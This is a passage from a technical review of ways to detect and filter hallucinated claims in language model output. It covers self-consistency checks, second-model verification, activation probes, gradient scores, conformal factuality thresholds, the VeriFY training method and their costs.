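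Choosing a more consistent model doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models from several companies produce material, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it met the original instruction. The models whose judgments more often agreed with their own output also repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66), so the result doesn't help identify which claims to distrust. The correlation across models is suggestive at best, because the study covered only ten models and the correlation weakens considerably if one of the 12 consistency tests is left out.

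### Asking a different model

A second model has different weights and may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have answered correctly, given a different wrong answer, or varied its answers. Llama is also much larger than Qwen, and two models of similar ability might share more errors.

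The visual task in *From Seeing to Reporting* gives similar results for newer models. When the second call went to a different model, the share of errors it repeated fell from 83% to 39% for GPT-6.1, from 73% to 48% for Gemini 3.8 and from 64% to 29% for Sonnet 5.5. A different model therefore exposes many more of the errors but still repeats a substantial share.

Entropy shows what resampling one model leaves out. Suppose model A always answers "Chicago" and model B always answers "New York". Each has a semantic entropy of zero. If we pool equal numbers of their answers, the entropy is 0.69, and all of it comes from disagreement between the models. In general,

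entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses this relation to judge computer programs. Resampling one model, however many times, measures only the first term on the right. If both models always give the same wrong answer, both terms are zero.

The second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), it reads the answer, and a program measures the probability it assigns to the text. If that probability is low, the system can switch to a stronger model. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this signal scored 0.803 on a measure of how much switching closes the accuracy gap between the weaker and stronger models, compared with 0.546 for the first model's own entropy.

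These methods are no longer self-checks, and they depend on how good the second model is, as SAC3's mixed results showed. Developers train most models on much of the same web text, so even a check that uses many models may miss a widespread misconception.

### Signals from inside the model

A model's activations may distinguish a true claim from a false one even when its answers don't. The usual approach is to train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. Probes in *The Confidence Manifold* scored 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy.

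Probes may not transfer well to new kinds of question. Tan and colleagues tested a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on self-consistent errors in science questions. It scored 0.79 when trained on science questions and 0.73 when trained on trivia. Chauhan trained a probe on the last layer of Llama 3 8B with trivia questions, and it scored 0.44 on unanswerable questions, no better than guessing. A probe on an earlier layer scored 0.63, so the activations did contain a weak signal.

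Tan and colleagues improved their probes by having a second model read the first model's answer. A second probe classifies the second model's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on self-consistent errors in science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When they used Qwen2.5 72B to check the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the best weighting gave zero weight to the smaller model's activations, so with a strong enough second model the method is no longer really a self-check.

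*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither a second model nor a trained probe. The paper suggests that a fact the model learned from many contexts is robust, whereas a memorised error is brittle, even if the model always repeats it.

To test an answer, their program first finds the name or other entity in it. It then computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would make that entity more or less probable. Next, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. The score is

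size of the original gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)

The cosine similarity is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An answer is suspect if its gradient is large and changes direction when the question is altered slightly.

Liew and colleagues tested the method on questions where five samples at temperature 1 had largely agreed. The table gives the method's AUROC beside that of semantic entropy, using the better of two versions.

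| Model and question set | Semantic entropy | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The gradient method did better in all six comparisons, but three of the gains are very small. Semantic entropy also stayed above 0.5 throughout, so some of the remaining answers must still have varied. This made the test easier than one limited to strictly self-consistent errors. The gradient method's results for Llama 2 7B on SQuAD, over all answers, range from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level, although Liew and colleagues describe the method as stable, with less than 2% variation. The idea is promising, but it needs testing on larger models.

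The remedies differ in what they require.

| Method | Still a self-check? | Needs answers marked right or wrong? | Needs access inside a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model answers the same question | No | No | No |
| A second model measures how improbable the answer is | No | No | Token probabilities of the second model |
| Probe on the same model | Yes | Yes | Activations |
| Probes on two models | No | Yes | Activations of both |
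| Gradient method | Yes | No | Weights and gradients |

Even the methods that produce a score without marked answers need some marked answers to choose a sensible cut-off. The last three methods also can't be used with a commercial model that provides only text.

### True claims that look unreliable

The opposite error is to flag a true claim because the model's answers vary. Suppose a program takes 15 samples and flags a claim if any of them disagrees with it. If the model gives the right answer 95% of the time, the program flags that true claim 54% of the time. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the false claim passes 46% of the time. A more lenient rule would flag fewer true claims but pass more false ones. Raising the temperature has the reverse effect, because the model's answers vary more for both kinds of claim.

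True claims that change with the prompt seem to be common. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested got roughly 25–30% of the answers right, but only 15–20% were both right and stable across prompts. Perhaps a third of the right answers therefore depended on details such as the order of the options. Ganesh and colleagues argue that these answers deserve as much caution as unstable wrong ones, because another prompt might have produced an error. That makes sense when judging a model's reliability, but deleting a true claim from a draft makes the draft worse.

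Differences in wording also cause false alarms, as they did with the BSkyB launch date, and the rule for matching answers can change the results substantially. Darshan and colleagues first matched answers by their words, then reanalyzed the same samples under a stricter rule that each answer must entail the other. LLaDA's share of Ghost errors on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%.

Gradient scores have a related weakness. Liew and colleagues warn that their method may flag true but rare facts, since a model may have memorised these from only a few examples. They consider this acceptable where errors have serious consequences, but it could be a problem for a user who wants a biography of an obscure chemist, because most of the facts in it would be rare.

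Even a fairly good detector can flag more true claims than false ones. Darshan and colleagues' most complete detector caught 66% of LLaDA's errors on trivia at a cut-off that allowed false alarms on up to 30% of right answers. In a draft with 80 true claims and 20 false ones, a detector with those rates would flag 24 true claims and about 13 false ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

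## What to do with a flagged claim, and what it costs

A check only ranks or flags claims. Someone still has to decide whether to correct a flagged claim, delete it, mark it as doubtful, or decline to answer.

Correcting a claim keeps the most information, but it requires the right fact, which a failed check doesn't always supply. For example, ChatGPT gave two birth years for William T. Freeman, and both were wrong, so replacing the first with the second would still have left an error. A correction is safer when several isolated answers agree with one another and disagree with the draft. If the answers are all different, the model is probably guessing, and deleting the claim makes more sense.

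Deleting flagged claims can't introduce a new false one, but it removes any true claims that the check flagged by mistake. This happened to more than a third of the true names in Llama 65B's lists. Marking a claim as doubtful removes nothing, but the reader then has to check it. The marks also have to be right fairly often, or readers may learn to ignore them. A detector like the one Darshan and colleagues tested can put most of its marks on true claims.

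Abstaining makes the most sense when a question has a single short answer, because deleting the only claim would also leave no answer. Abstaining from a whole biography discards every correct claim to avoid a few false ones.

### Where to set the threshold

Deleting, marking and abstaining all need a threshold, the score at which a claim is too suspect to keep. Suppose a draft has ten claims, and the model answers an isolated question about each claim ten times. The invented numbers below show how many answers agree with each claim.

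| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| The claim is | false | true | false | false | true | true | true | false | true | true |

A program then deletes every claim with too few matching answers.

| Answers needed to keep a claim | False claims removed (of 4) | True claims lost (of 6) | True share of what remains |
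|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

A stricter threshold doesn't always make the remaining text more accurate. Raising it from 5 to 8 deletes three true claims and no false ones. Claim H is false, but it stays in the text because the model usually repeats it. If all ten answers had agreed with H, no threshold could have removed it without also removing J.

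The best threshold depends on how bad it is to leave in a false claim compared with losing a true one. If each true claim lost counts as 1 and each false claim left in counts as c, the total penalty is 3c at a threshold of 1, c + 1 at a threshold of 5, and 4 at a threshold of 9. Of these, 9 is best when c is above 3, and 5 is best when c is between 0.5 and 3. A doctor checking a drug dose would presumably choose a much higher c than someone collecting names for a pub quiz.

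### Conformal factuality

Nobody knows which claims in a new draft are false, so the threshold has to come from other drafts. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level.

The user first picks an acceptable error rate, α. People then label every claim in the model's answers to n example queries as true or false, and a program scores the claims. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims and continues to do so at every stricter setting. For the ten claims above, that threshold is 9. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

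(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

for all new answers. With 50 labelled answers and an α of 0.2, this is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the program uses the 41st.

The reasoning behind this is fairly simple. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new query comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 positions in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st labelled threshold is therefore 41/51, or just over 80%. In general,

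probability that every remaining claim is true ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee applies to whole answers, which is much stricter than having 80% of the claims be true. It requires the labelled queries and the new query to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with random draws from one pool. The model, its settings and the scoring method also have to stay the same. A language model rewrites the surviving claims as prose, and the guarantee covers that prose only if the rewriting adds no new claims.

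The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then have to be so strict that little text survived. An empty answer counts as correct, so the method can always reach its target by abstaining. Likewise, if errors that the model repeats every time are common enough among the labelled answers, the threshold rises until almost nothing passes.

#### How much the filter removed

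Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 queries from each of three datasets, and they labelled the claims themselves using Google. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the query five more times and judge whether each new answer supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated. They used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. This method is similar to SelfCheckGPT, but it scores individual claims instead of sentences.

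| Queries | Fully correct answers before | Fully correct answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Competition mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The last column counts true and false claims together, so it overstates how much useful material was lost. At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the losses were spread across biographies rather than confined to the hard ones. The biography of Katsunosuke Hori, for example, kept only the claims that he is a Japanese actor and voice actor known for anime and video games. One athlete's biography lost every claim, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

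The guarantee is an average over queries, so a filter with an 80% target could be right 95% of the time about famous people and 50% of the time about obscure ones. Accuracy also depends on which labelled examples happen to be chosen. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 queries into halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

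They also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true (70% for biographies). The filter then removed fewer claims, but they considered the gain small.

#### When the labelled examples no longer match

Changing the model can break the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using labelled GPT-4 output and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest in mathematics. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that changing only the model's settings after choosing the threshold can also break the guarantee, though it covers only tasks with a fixed set of possible answers.

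Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Factuality again fell below the target. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the labelled examples restored it, but this made the threshold stricter and left many more answers empty. Most of their scoring methods had access to a reference text. When they removed the reference from one scorer on mathematics problems, the filter kept fewer true claims, so a self-check with no reference would probably lose more true claims than their results suggest.

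#### Deleting claims or choosing another answer

Deleting claims works best when they stand alone. A biography is still useful without a birthplace, but a proof with a missing step may be useless. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the threshold to whole answers. In its experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each query, GPT-4o rated every claim from 0 to 1, and the product of an answer's ratings was its score. The method draws at random from the answers that pass the threshold, with abstention as another option. The chance of abstaining is 10% if all 20 answers pass and 69% if only one does.

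In mathematics, deleting claims left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Choosing among whole solutions worked better, and the solutions it returned were more often complete as the target rose. In biographies, the whole answers it returned contained more claims than the filtered ones. But GPT-5.4 judged the filtered biographies better on average when abstentions were included. It seems to have rated a short biography above a refusal, which human readers might not do. When the model answered, whole answers were also slightly more likely than filtered ones to contain a false claim.

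These results suggest deleting flagged claims from descriptive text, but choosing between whole answers or refusing to answer when the steps depend on one another. But Emmenegger and colleagues used a stronger model to score the claims, so their experiment doesn't show how well a model could do this with its own scores.

### Counting the model calls

The compute needed for a check depends on how many times the program calls the model and how much the model writes each time. The table covers a draft with 20 claims, one in each sentence, and leaves out the call that wrote the draft. It assumes 500 tokens for the draft, 20 for each question or short answer, and one for each verdict.

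| Check | Calls | Total calls | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-review | 1 review that includes the rewrite | 1 | 500 |
| Factored verification | 1 plan, 20 answers, 1 revision | 22 | 1,300 |
| 20 whole resamples | 20 samples, 400 comparisons | 420 | 10,400 |
| 5 answers to a question about each claim | 1 plan, 100 answers, 100 comparisons | 201 | 2,500 |

The two sampling methods end with scores. A program can then delete or mark claims without another call, but smoothing the remaining text takes one more call. Factor+revise adds 20 cross-checks to factored verification, bringing the total to 42 calls.

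Many of the calls can run in parallel. In factored verification, the 20 answers don't depend on one another, so the user waits for three rounds: planning, answering and revising. The questions about each claim also take three rounds, with all 100 answers in one batch and all 100 comparisons in the next. Whole resamples don't depend on the draft, so the model can write them alongside it, and only the comparisons have to wait. The method with the most calls can therefore be one of the fastest if enough computing capacity is available, although running calls in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation.

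The 400 comparisons also require a lot of input, since each includes a 500-token sample, for a total of 200,000 tokens. Comparing a sample with all 20 claims in one prompt reduces the number of comparisons to 20. Mohri and Hashimoto did this with five samples, so their whole procedure takes about 12 calls: one to split the draft into claims, five samples, five comparisons and one rewrite. Using fewer samples may reduce accuracy only slightly, since SelfCheckGPT did nearly as well with 4 samples as with 20.

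At the other extreme, Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for checking biographies uses 18 answers per claim, so 20 claims require 360 answers, plus the work of comparing them.

A small entailment model can make the comparisons instead of a large language model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat much larger language models at scoring claims against a reference text. They describe it as over 100 times cheaper to run than gpt-oss-20b, but by their own estimates it needs only about 29 times less computation for 2,000 tokens.

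All these counts are for a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before each short answer, which would add far more tokens to 100 separate answers than to one review.

### VeriFY: training the model to run the check

Another way to avoid the extra calls is to train the model to check itself while it answers. *Do I Really Know?* introduces one such method, VeriFY. The trained model writes a record of its check, called a verification trace, and then either answers or declines. This takes one call, although the output is longer.

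To build a training trace, the model first answers a trivia question. A stronger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a verification question. The original model answers it in a context that doesn't contain its first answer, then answers the trivia question again with the verification question and answer in context. Gemma judges whether the two answers to the trivia question agree. The trace ends with the answer if they agree and with a refusal if they don't.

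In one VeriFY trace, the model was asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it said Dwight Eisenhower. The verification question asked which leader held office in the year the strip began. The model correctly answered Harry Truman, then gave Truman again as its revised answer. Because this contradicted its first answer, the trace ended with the model declining to answer. VeriFY thus teaches the model to abstain rather than correct itself, even when it has just produced the right answer.

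The researchers kept a trace only if the first answer was right and the answers agreed, or if it was wrong and they disagreed. This makes the training examples consistent, but it removes every case in which the model repeated its error, so the training includes no examples of declining to answer when agreement is misleading.

#### Why false stages stay out of the loss

Training a language model on a text makes each token of that text more probable. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce:

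loss = −(sum of ln p over the tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given everything before it. If the trace above counted in full, training would make the model more likely to write that Eisenhower was president in 1950. VeriFY therefore leaves the tokens of false answers out of the sum. They remain in the context, so the model still learns what to write after a wrong answer. A stricter version also leaves out everything before the last false answer.

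Leaving out the false answers helped only a little. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, in per cent.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Trained to decline questions it had got wrong | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| Declines when sampled answers disagree | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 |
| VeriFY, full trace in the loss | 73.8 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
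| VeriFY, false answers left out | 75.0 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| VeriFY, everything up to the last false answer left out | 75.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

With false answers left out of the loss, VeriFY removed 4.7 points of wrong answers and 4.9 points of right ones. Abstaining on disagreement removed 12.7 points of wrong answers and 21.5 points of right ones. By the same reasoning as for the ten claims, abstaining on disagreement is better if a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as a lost right one, and VeriFY is better otherwise. If the two are equally bad, VeriFY is hardly worth using on these numbers.

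The sampling method may also have done unusually badly here. It kept an answer if at least half of the new samples agreed with it, and a more lenient rule would have kept more right answers. The researchers noticed that the smaller Llama and Qwen models often failed to judge whether two answers agreed. On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods were much closer: sampling got 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong, while VeriFY got 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong.

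Results were weaker on questions from other datasets. On Natural Questions, VeriFY lowered Llama's wrong answers from 33.2% to 27.3%, but its right answers fell further, from 64.7% to 56.6%. On FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, Llama with VeriFY still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones (36.2% and 35.0%).

VeriFY needs no outside help after training, but its training relied on TriviaQA's reference answers to identify false first and revised answers, and on two stronger models to judge the verification answers. The traces also had to come from a closely related model. Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of questions after training on traces from Qwen2.5 7B, compared with about 15% after training on its own traces.

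#### Whether the check is still isolated

When the researchers built VeriFY's traces, the model answered the verification questions without seeing its first answer. But each finished trace is one continuous text that begins with that answer. When the trained model writes its own trace, the first answer is therefore already in its context when it reaches the verification question. VeriFY thus seems not to isolate the verification questions in use, which makes it more like the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification.

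Training may partly make up for this. The model was trained on verification answers that it gave in isolation, and it may have learned to give similar ones even when its first answer is in the context. Comparing the trained model's verification answers with and without the first answer in context would test this, but no one has published such a comparison.

The verification questions can also reveal the first answer. The researchers tried nine kinds of question and used the four that scored best. Judging by the published scores, these probably included questions about timelines and questions with mutually exclusive alternatives. In the paper's example, a model has wrongly named Toronto as Canada's capital, and the timeline question is when and why Toronto became the capital. A question like this contains the false claim, so the model would have seen it even while the traces were being built.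 Rephrasing the original question avoids this and scored best.

### Side effects on creativity

A model that checks its facts might also become less inventive. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming problems and short stories with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It distinguished convergent creativity (solving a problem within its constraints) from divergent creativity (producing varied or unusual ideas).

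Chain-of-Verification raised divergent creativity on most models and left convergent creativity about the same. In programming, the relative gain in divergent creativity reached about 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and 2–4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, while Mistral 7B ranged from a 3% loss to a 2% gain. In stories, the two Llama models tested gained roughly 5–8% and Mistral about 2%. Two other methods of reducing hallucination didn't have this effect. DoLa, which changes token probabilities by contrasting the model's earlier and later layers, lowered divergent creativity slightly, and looking up documents made little difference.

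Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification questions lead a model to consider more alternatives, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't compare Chain-of-Verification with writing a second draft, which might add variety too. Their measure for code counts techniques that don't appear in human solutions, whether or not the program works. For stories, they measured how rarely word sequences repeat, a score that would also rise if verification shortened the stories, as it shortened Llama 65B's biographies.

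They also didn't measure how many false claims the methods removed in these tasks, or say whether the model answered the verification questions in isolation. The results are mild evidence that Chain-of-Verification doesn't make a model's writing less varied, but they don't show how much creativity a model would lose for a given gain in accuracy.
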